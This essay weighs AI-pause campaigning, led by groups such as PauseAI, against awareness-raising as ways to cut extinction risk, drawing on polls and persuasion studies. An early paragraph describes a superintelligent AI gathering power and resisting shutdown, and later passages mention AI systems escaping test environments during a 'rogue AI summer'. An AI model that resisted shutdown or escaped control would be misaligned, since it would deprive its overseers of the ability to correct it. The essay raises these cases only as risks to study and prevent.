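# Campaigning for an AI Pause or Raising Public Awareness: Which Reduces Existential Risk More?

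## The two strategies and how each is meant to work

Pause campaigning and awareness-raising both aim to lower the existential risk from artificial intelligence through public opinion. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Pause campaigners publicly organise people to demand a pause, which is a halt to developing more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Awareness-raisers try to inform people of the danger and persuade them to take it seriously, without organising them behind one policy.

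### Why some researchers are afraid, and why they look to the public

Developers train a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet inspect the result and reliably predict what it will aim for in situations unlike its training. People can usually notice and correct faults in present systems. The fear is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power and stop people from switching it off, and it might succeed. Another worry is that governments and firms will gradually hand decisions to AI until people can no longer take them back, even without a takeover.

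Opinions on how likely this is differ widely. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), protesters gathered outside Downing Street in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Yann LeCun, then AI chief at Meta, compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", which *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes as the sceptics' view.

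People who think the danger is real mostly blame competition for why nobody stops developing AI. The company with the best model can charge more for it, and the leading country gains economic and strategic power. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that even people inside the laboratories who understand the risk therefore have strong incentives to put capabilities before safety. Restraint in one country would not be enough. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty, starts from the premise that superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere.

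Governments could bind all the competitors at once, and public pressure could get governments to act. In *Explaining the Joke*, a volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI describes starting out on technical safety work and concluding that commercial incentives would not produce safe AI. The volunteer reasons that government policy can change those incentives, and that voters set the incentives of politicians. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, written for PauseAI in mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes illustrate the point with an invented story. An expert briefs a member of the European Parliament, who is more or less convinced but does nothing because her constituents never write to her about AI. They also cite a real member, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels and asked for more public support.

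One politician's remark is weak evidence, and there are cases on the other side. Da Rui and Fournes themselves note that governments reached earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency, meaning voters who visibly care about an issue and may vote or act on it. When a critic brought up the "Fable ban", a one-off executive ban that also came without a constituency, Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, conceded that policymakers sometimes act without public pressure. He makes the narrower claim that a binding and lasting international halt needs a counterforce, because it would hurt a powerful industry and frustrate governments that want supremacy. He adds that one executive can undo overnight what another did overnight. This is a fair answer, but it ties the case for mobilising the public to policies about as ambitious as a treaty, and people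 who seek more modest policies have less need of a movement.

### Two tests and four boxes

Two tests separate the strategies. The first is whether the work includes a policy demand, which is something a government or company should do. The second is whether it organises people or only informs them. Organising means gathering supporters, staying in contact with them and giving them things to do together, so a book can persuade a million readers without organising any of them.

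| | Organises people | Only informs people |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a policy demand | PauseAI | A book or signed statement calling for a halt |
| Carries no policy demand | Local discussion groups | Explainer videos |

Work counts as pause campaigning if it passes both tests and demands a pause. Everything else in the table counts as awareness-raising, and explainer videos are the purest example.

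Another organiser besides PauseAI is Irreplaceable, which held a walkout on October 20, 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, where protesters also wanted Congress to regulate AI more thoughtfully.

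*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the best-known book that makes a policy demand, calling for an international halt. The March 2023 open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause also counts as campaigning for a pause. The one-sentence statement on extinction risk published two months later named no policy, so it counts as raising awareness, as do explainer videos such as those by the YouTube educator Rob Miles.

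Discussion groups are the least visible of the four. PauseAI includes neighbouring AI safety communities on its map of local groups, and its German chapter looks to such communities for people to lead new branches. *Explaining the Joke*, written by a volunteer, criticises groups that only talk because community building by itself turns into a social club, though it adds that actions by themselves feel like work.

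Some cases are hard to classify. If the presenter of an explainer video ends by asking viewers to write to their representative, the video carries a demand only if they are to ask for something specific, such as a treaty, rather than just say they are worried. Either way, the presenter has not organised them, since he does not know who wrote and cannot ask them again. That changes if the video links to a campaign that keeps in touch with them. PauseAI's tool Activoice lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute to politicians chosen by each national chapter. Da Rui and Fournes report that it gave PauseAI its first real participation numbers. *Explaining the Joke* recommends holding an information session and a letter-writing workshop in the same room on one evening, then asking to meet the representative, which is plainly organising.

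Organising thus comes in degrees, and Fournes sets a high standard for it. He sees a signature or a newsletter subscription as only superficial involvement. PauseAI wants people who treat the issue as their own and bring their friends along. He is comparing PauseAI with groups such as ControlAI, which briefs politicians and gathers supporters on a budget he estimates at about ten times PauseAI's. By his standard, much of what looks like campaigning would count as informing.

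Whole organisations are even harder to sort. The Existential Risk Observatory mainly works on informing the public, but it also proposes a treaty. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which states would pause when AI safety institutes determine that the risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. The Observatory presents this as an alternative to the immediate pause PauseAI wants, which it believes many people find politically unpalatable. Yet Otto Barten of the Observatory sits on PauseAI's board. PauseAI also writes articles, makes videos and gives talks. The two tests therefore work best when applied to a single activity, such as one video or one protest.

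### The chain from public opinion to lower risk

Both strategies rely on the same chain of six links.

1. Hear: people learn that advanced AI might cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Believe: they come to think the warning true, or likely enough to matter.
3. Rank it high: the issue gains salience, which means that they place it above most of the other issues they care about.
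4. Act: some of them write letters, change their vote, give money, protest or join a group.
5. Politicians respond: officials notice and change what they propose, vote for or sign.
6. Policy lowers risk: the new rules in fact make a catastrophe less likely.

If any link fails completely, the links before it achieve nothing, which is why a formula for the chain multiplies its terms.

Awareness-raisers work on hearing and believing, and to some extent on ranking. They leave the later links to other groups or to events. Pause campaigners work mainly on acting and on the response of politicians, though their protests also attract press coverage, which helps new people hear the message. Their choice of demand also affects the last link, because it influences which policy a worried public will press for, but they leave the drafting of that policy to others. *An International Agreement to Prevent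 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, limits on the computation used in training, and tracking of AI chips to verify those limits.

The argument for organisers is based on the gap between believing in a cause and acting on it. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous American civil rights campaign. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their earlier organising experience, and less in the strength of their conviction. Da Rui and Fournes also cite Damon Centola's work on "complex contagion", which found that people take up demanding or controversial behaviour after repeated contact with several others they trust, whereas easy actions spread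 through wide exposure. Both findings suggest that a broadcast will produce few activists. They apply much less to voting, which is private and takes little effort, and a politician may care more about votes than about marches.

These writings offer weaker evidence about how politicians respond. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the historian Charles Tilly's idea that a movement impresses leaders through its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and they argue that representatives judge mass letters more by volume and effort than by prose. They add that a politician who is alone in voicing an unusual worry takes all the blame if it proves wrong, so visible supporters make it safer to speak. The volunteer in *Explaining the Joke* thinks that five to ten personal letters could be enough to shift a representative on a new issue, a figure that comes from personal interviews. If it is right, it partly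 weakens the case for a mass movement, because the audience of one good video could supply ten letters.

Much depends on which link in the chain is weakest, and PauseAI's writings are inconsistent about this. PauseAI says in its account of its strategy that lack of public support is not the problem, since most people already want AI to slow down, but it also lists public awareness as a requirement for a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes call concern about AI widespread and "almost entirely unorganised", yet elsewhere in the same post they describe most of the population as oblivious to catastrophic risk. These statements are consistent only if many people worry about AI without having extinction in mind. A founding director of PauseAI Australia supports that reading in a comment under the post, estimating that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks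 or grievances. If so, awareness-raisers still have work to do early in the chain, and organisers who rely on existing concern will partly be recruiting people who care more about other issues.

### PauseAI's demand and its two routes to a pause

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI is now a federation of national chapters and local groups that share a message and run their own campaigns.

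PauseAI says its goal has not changed since its founding, but the wording has. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted to ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, unless their safety could be guaranteed. The ban would have covered models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more than 10^25 operations of training computation, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency similar to the one for atomic energy would have approved large training runs, and narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would have remained unrestricted. Companies passed those thresholds long ago. PauseAI now demands a worldwide halt to building frontier AI "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", without specifying a numerical threshold.

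The charter that PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March instead calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place". If governments agreed on binding standards before researchers knew how to make a superintelligence safe, the pause would end under the charter but continue under the other wording. The campaigners put their demand more simply to the public. "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI," Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

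PauseAI's main route to a pause is a treaty. A small group of countries would begin negotiations, probably at a summit, and others would join, as happened with the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. In September 2026 Fournes suggested asking President Trump to negotiate a pause treaty with Xi Jinping and asking the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to convene a summit for one.

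The other route is through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause, so its members can lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. Persuading one government might be enough, whereas a treaty needs several. But that government would bear the cost alone, and AI companies could keep using the chips they already own. This route is also hard to reconcile with da Rui and Fournes's promise that PauseAI's demand is "never a unilateral pause".

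Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument, and they would back a better one if it appeared. They chose a single demand because they think a movement cannot rally behind a hedged list of options. Fournes adds that a precise demand makes a movement harder for politicians to capture. They want to build a constituency that would also support red lines, an international agency or better verification. If they are right, campaigning for a pause can have value even if no pause happens.

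PauseAI US is a separate organisation, founded and directed by Holly Elmore and registered in California in January 2024, according to PauseAI. It also wants an international treaty, and Elmore writes in *Pause World* that she would count even a bilateral one between the United States and China as an improvement. But it differs from PauseAI in how it expects to do good. *Donate to help Pause AI* says that PauseAI US expects most of its effect to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable, so that more moderate safety measures become possible. It also calls the demand for a pause an excellent frame for educating the public, which brings the organisation's work close to awareness-raising. PauseAI has since publicly broken with PauseAI US. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* objects in part to attacks on people's character, and several commenters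 replied that a movement against AI companies has to be able to judge the people who run them.

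## What the public already knows, fears and wants

American polls on AI can seem to contradict one another because pollsters measure four different things. Awareness means that the danger comes to mind. Concern is how worried people feel about AI, salience is how important they rank it against other issues, and support means backing a particular policy. One person can score high on some of these and low on the rest. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pollster would count him as concerned, though his answer has nothing to do with extinction.

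### Awareness: how many people think of AI unprompted

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has measured spontaneous awareness, the share of people who name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes the method. The Observatory recruits 300 American adults who are fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. It asks them to list three events, the most probable first, that could "potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Anyone who lists AI or something similar counts as aware. "Robots" and "computers" qualify, but "technology" does not.

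The Observatory does not publish a margin of error with these figures, but readers can calculate it. For a share p of n people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 34% of 300 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or 5.4 percentage points either way. The margin on a change between two waves is the square root of the sum of the two waves' squared margins.

| Wave | Named AI | Margin (points) | Change (points) | Margin on the change |
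|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | ±7.2 |

The latest rise is thus larger than chance would easily explain, though its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. The figures do not establish the Observatory's more tentative suggestion that awareness is now rising faster than before. Awareness rose by about 1.25 points a month in 2026, against 0.45 a month over the previous 20 months, but both rates depend on the December 2025 wave. If that wave was low by chance, it made the earlier rise look slower and the later one faster. Allowing for this, the difference between the rates is about 0.8 points a month, with a margin of error of 1.1, so it could be zero.

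These margins cover only random sampling error, and the sample has other problems. People who take online surveys for pay probably spend more time around AI than most Americans do. The Observatory says that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Unless the mix of people on Prolific has changed, the trend is more reliable, because the same problems affect every wave.

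A larger poll suggests that the Observatory's 24% is too high. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. Only 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 15% for volcanoes and tsunamis. Seeing AI on a list should make people more likely to choose it, yet the share was lower than the 24% who named it unprompted to the Observatory four months later. The comparison is not exact, because a list also reminds people of other causes, such as asteroids and pandemics, and YouGov did not limit its question to the next 100 years. Still, in both polls most Americans did not put AI among the most likely causes of extinction.

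According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 76% of adults in June and July had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, about the same as in the spring.

### Concern: widespread, but mostly about other things

The share of people who say they are concerned about AI depends on the answers a poll offers. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) let people tick any feelings that applied, and 47% ticked "concerned" and 23% ticked "scared". Fox News asked voters in December 2025 how worried they were, and 63% said they were extremely or very worried, up seven points in two years.

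Several pollsters found that attitudes toward AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes also worsened in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, after improving for two years. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024.

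The Annenberg Center found no further worsening in public opinion of AI in the first half of 2026. It interviewed mostly the same people twice, which detects change better than drawing a new sample. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% in the spring to 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error.

Much of this concern is about everyday life. Across the two waves, Annenberg asked about 13 areas that AI might affect, and people most often expected harm to privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Neither extinction nor loss of control was on the list, but other polls have found that most people worry about control too. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. About eight in ten told the Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC) in September that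 keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, roughly as many as said so about protecting workers. So loss of control is not a strange idea to the public, but someone who fears that AI will hurt people does not necessarily think it could kill everyone.

### Salience: near the bottom of the list

Gallup (2026) measures salience with an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate row for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1% in September 2026, compared with 30% for the government and poor leadership, 13% for the cost of living and 10% for immigration.

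Gallup may have counted some answers about AI under other categories, such as unemployment (1%) or other non-economic problems (5%). Even if every answer in those two categories was about AI, the total would be about 7%, below immigration.

Direct questions about AI give a very different impression. In an AP-NORC poll, eight in ten respondents said human control of AI should be a high priority. But people who rate goals one at a time can call all of them important. Elections force them to rank issues, so Gallup's question is the better guide to how they will vote.

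Politicians cannot safely ignore AI just because it stood at 1%. In the same month abortion also stood at 1% and gun control below half a percent, yet few American politicians would call either issue harmless. Both have organised constituencies that remember how their representatives voted. A small group can therefore matter a great deal even while the rest of the public thinks about prices. This helps the case for organisers, who need committed people more than a high average ranking.

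Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Voters who care about AI therefore cannot express this just by choosing a party.

### Support: a pause is popular until there is a milder option

Polls in 2023 already showed majority support among Americans for an AI pause. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of the population would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, using several wordings. Rethink Priorities thought its figure might be lower because it described the proposal more neutrally.

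The newest polls vary far more. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Its result is one of the more reliable because the respondents came from a randomly recruited panel. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, asked about an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. The most revealing figures come from *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours stronger regulation. AIPI described a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and offered it against two different alternatives.

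| What people were asked | In favour | Other answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | 64% | 8% too slow, about a quarter about right | Labow |
| An immediate pause until AI is proved safe | just under two-thirds | – | Future of Life Institute |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 82% | 8% disagree | AIPI |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% for the ban | 17% for no regulation | AIPI |
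| The same ban, or mandatory guardrails? | 21% for the ban | 66% for guardrails | AIPI |

AIPI worded the ban almost identically in two questions, but support for it fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from doing nothing to requiring safety measures. Since 63% chose the ban over doing nothing and 66% chose safety measures over the ban, at least 29% of voters must have done both. These voters find a pause acceptable, but it is not their first choice. Democrats supported the ban somewhat more than Republicans did, but only 26% of Democrats chose it over safety measures.

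This is hard to reconcile with the 82% who wanted no smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. If companies cannot control it, that position amounts to a pause. Perhaps people assume that guardrails would achieve the same thing, since AIPI's description of them included preventing AI from evading human control. An expert who thinks nobody knows how to build such guardrails would say that these voters are choosing an option that does not exist. CBS News summarized its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

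Americans are also less sure about the international part of the demand. In AIPI's poll, 55% wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% did not. Fox News (2026) polled voters in May and found 51% for coordinating with other countries and 49% for acting independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently. PauseAI's treaty would require much more than coordination on standards, and it would also need the support of other governments, whose citizens these polls do not cover.

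### Is the public already persuaded?

If PauseAI is right that most people already want AI to slow down, telling more people about the danger adds little, and campaigners should turn that agreement into pressure on politicians.

Good evidence supports the claim. In addition to AP-NORC's 64%, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% think AI is moving too fast, as reported in TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. AP-NORC found majorities in both parties, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that 74% think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

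People can also want AI slowed without having extinction in mind. Even if everyone the Observatory counts as aware thinks AI is moving too fast, they would account for only 34 of AP-NORC's 64 points, leaving roughly 30% of the public who want slower development without naming AI as an extinction risk. This is only a rough estimate because the samples differ so much, but the Observatory also found that some of the people it counts as unaware support a government-mandated pause.

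Polls can overstate support for AI regulation because agreeing with a pollster commits voters to nothing, but AIPI found majority support even when it presented counterarguments. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each of three statements presented without a counterargument, on control before building, an "off switch" and Congress addressing the risk of losing control. On several other questions, AIPI included critics' arguments, such as that government testing could slow American AI development. Support on those ranged from 55% for shared international standards to 70% for cybersecurity requirements. The policies also differed, so the counterarguments may not explain the whole gap.

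The more serious difficulty for PauseAI's argument is that wanting AI to slow down does not imply wanting it paused. A politician who hears from a majority that AI is moving too fast can respond with safety tests or a new agency, and most of that majority would accept this. The public already supports regulation, but campaigners who want an international halt still have to persuade most people that guardrails will not be enough.

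People's reasons for support also matter. Someone who wants AI slowed because of jobs might be content with retraining or a ban on self-driving trucks, neither of which would do much to prevent extinction. Otto, writing for the Observatory when its figure was 24%, thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. With the figure at 34%, a majority may be closer, but two-thirds of the sample still do not name AI.

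Raising awareness of AI risk would not necessarily increase support for a pause. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to favour both slowing it and banning advanced systems. This is encouraging for awareness-raisers, but people who distrusted AI companies also favoured restrictions, and a single survey cannot show whether learning about the risk changed anyone's mind. A person can also take extinction seriously and still think guardrails are the right response. An explainer video that names no policy does not challenge that view, whereas a campaigner for a pause has to argue against it.

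The public already believes AI should be slowed and regulated, but most people don't think of extinction unprompted or prefer a pause to guardrails, and very few rank AI as their top issue. PauseAI is right that many people agree with it, but much of that support is for a milder demand than its own.

### Did campaigns or AI itself change people's minds?

The rise from 7% to 34% may not be due to awareness campaigns. The Observatory guesses that this year's rise came from faster progress in AI capabilities and what it calls the "rogue AI summer", a run of incidents that got heavy press coverage. Its guess is more believable because its main work is informing the public, which gives it every reason to credit campaigns instead.

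The timing of the earlier waves is only modest evidence that campaigns move this figure. It rose between December 2022 and April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but the March 2023 open letter also fell in that period, so either could have caused the rise. Over the next 12 months, which included the one-sentence statement on extinction and the founding of PauseAI, the measured rise was three points, within the margin of error. If campaigns alone could move the figure quickly, that year should have shown it, although a sample of 300 could have missed a rise of several points.

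General attitudes toward AI do not follow the campaigns closely either. Semafor reports that attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026, although campaigners were active the whole time. Worry about jobs is one likely reason they worsened. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026).

Opinion can move much faster when AI affects people's own area. In the four months between Annenberg's two survey waves, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%, while views of AI's overall effect on the country barely changed. Here too, the effects of events and campaigns are hard to separate. Developers were proposing more data centres while residents organised against them and candidates made them an issue in the midterm elections.

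Events and campaigns probably also depend on each other. A report that an AI system has escaped its test environment is more likely to make people think of extinction if they have already heard the argument connecting the two, or if a journalist finds someone to explain it. In that case, the rise in concern can't be divided into a share for campaigns and a share for events, because neither would have had its full effect without the other. Long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are also rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, so pollsters can't easily settle the matter. To find out what a message does by itself, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others.

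## What broadcasting achieves

Most researchers who have tested messages about AI risk asked people a few questions, showed them an article or a video, and then asked the questions again. These tests cover broadcasting, or communication from one source to many people. They measure changes of mind much better than changes of behaviour.

### Articles, videos and a lecture

The Existential Risk Observatory ran its first test in December 2022 on ten groups of 50 American or Dutch adults. It asked its usual question about three possible causes of extinction, showed each group an article or video about the danger from AI, and then asked again. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, ranging from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos worked better than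 articles.

In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the test on 350 Americans with seven items from outlets such as CNN, Time and Fox News. By the same measure, between about 30% and 52% became more aware, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Yudkowsky's Time article calling for AI development to be shut down raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction the most, by 11 points.

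That round also measured support for the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. The Observatory reports that 24% of participants said laboratories should stop training systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months before they saw an item, and 39% said so afterwards. Support for a government moratorium if laboratories did not pause quickly by themselves rose from 22% to 35%. Participants could also answer "maybe", and the share who rejected a laboratory pause fell from 39% to 27%.

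This is the most direct evidence that broadcasting can build support for a pause, but several of the items advocated as well as informed. In CNN's item, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why laboratories must pause their experiments, and CNBC's made the case for a six-month pause. After each of these, 54% favoured a laboratory pause, the highest share for any item. Support also rose after most items whose headlines did not mention a pause, though it fell after one from Fox News. With only 50 people per item, the 54% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the items cannot be ranked with confidence. The averages are more reliable, and they suggest that many people will accept a demand when they hear it with the reasons for it, at least immediately afterwards.

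A lecture gives people more time with the argument. In March 2026 Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 audience members before and after the event. They were asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

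The typical change was much smaller than that. Participants chose among seven ranges instead of naming a number, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, which appears as a jump of 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. People who knew less about the topic moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
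|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is encouraging for anyone trying to reach the general public, who are mostly new to the argument. But newcomers may change their minds easily, in which case a good speaker for the other side could have moved them just as far the other way. The experts' decline comes from just two people.

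The newest experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers gave 97 of their 815 participants a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. These readers then had a worse view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not (the Bayes factor).

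The Doomsday readers also lost confidence in safety testing, though the evidence for this is weaker, partly because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. Views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. A frightening text can therefore make people gloomier about AI without clearly changing the belief that matters most to campaigners, though 97 readers may have been too few to detect a change.

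### What the tests leave unknown

None of these results compares people who got the message with similar people who did not. Hou and colleagues assigned participants to packets at random, and most participants read neutral explainers, but they compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. Some of the change may therefore come from the test itself. Someone who has just watched a video about AI causing extinction can write "AI" when asked what could cause extinction, without having changed any belief. People may also guess which answer the researcher hopes for. The same doubt applies to a pilot by Noah Wilson, in which 52% of readers became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks after a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation.

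In the poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research group AI Impacts showed each participant one of eleven short arguments and asked them to estimate the probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after. One argument served as a placebo, claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average. Across the whole poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest did not change them. The placebo raised estimates more often than two of the real arguments did, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

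AI Impacts calls its poll small and scrappy, and a paragraph of text is less persuasive than a good video, so the effect of broadcasting could exceed 1.3 points. The poll still gives reason to doubt the larger effects in the other tests, because people evidently change their answers for reasons unrelated to the argument. In an earlier, smaller round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. Outside a test, AI companies and sceptics will supply the counterarguments. Kestin raised some at Harvard and estimates still rose, but Soares was on stage to answer them.

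The participants also differed from the public. A commenter on the Observatory's results warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The people at the Harvard talk had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and 93% of those who answered both surveys had agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left because the talk had not convinced them, the average rise is too high.

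Paid participants also read to the end, and Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test. Real audiences can scroll past or stop watching, so the effect per person reached should be smaller than the effect per participant.

The largest gap in the evidence is how long the effects last. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience on a single evening, and Hou and colleagues did so in a single session. The Observatory did not measure duration in its first study either, though it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Alarm that fades within an hour does not help a treaty months later. No study tracked whether people went on to write a letter, vote or donate, so the tests support only the claim that many people, especially newcomers, will report more worry right after a good presentation.

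### What a minute of attention costs

Even a small effect can be worth buying if it is cheap enough. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out what donors get for their money. Both are involved with Manifund, a platform that funds such videos. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

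The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where creators supplied no data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watch a third of a video on average. The other three are judgements:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. Most channels should fall between 1 and 10, while an audience made up of only the American president might score a billion.
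- Qf is fidelity, or how well the message gets across. The average minute of Robert Miles's videos scores 1. If a donor would trade four minutes of another video for one of his, that video scores a quarter.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. It runs from 1 for the ideal message to −1 for its exact opposite.

Qm bears directly on the choice between pause campaigning and awareness-raising. In Abramovitch's example, a donor most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and values the message "pause AI" half as much, so a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. Another donor could reverse the two scores. The formula therefore cannot show whether videos should call for a pause, because the donor must decide that before using it.

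For example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos, at a cost of $1 million over about ten years, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. He set Qa at 12 because practically everyone he asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first. With the other two factors at 1, the result is 31.6 × 12 = 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, somewhat above the 150 to 300 he gives for good channels in general.

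For comparison, Abramovitch used a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, which cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans. That is about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar, or 24 after he multiplied by an audience factor of 3. On the adjusted figures, Miles's videos beat the advertisement by roughly 16 to 1. Without the adjustment the advantage is only 4 to 1, and the rest comes from the higher audience factor Abramovitch gave Miles. He based that factor on conversations with about 50 people, most of whom he met socially at two gatherings, and he acknowledges that they lean towards San Francisco and AI safety.

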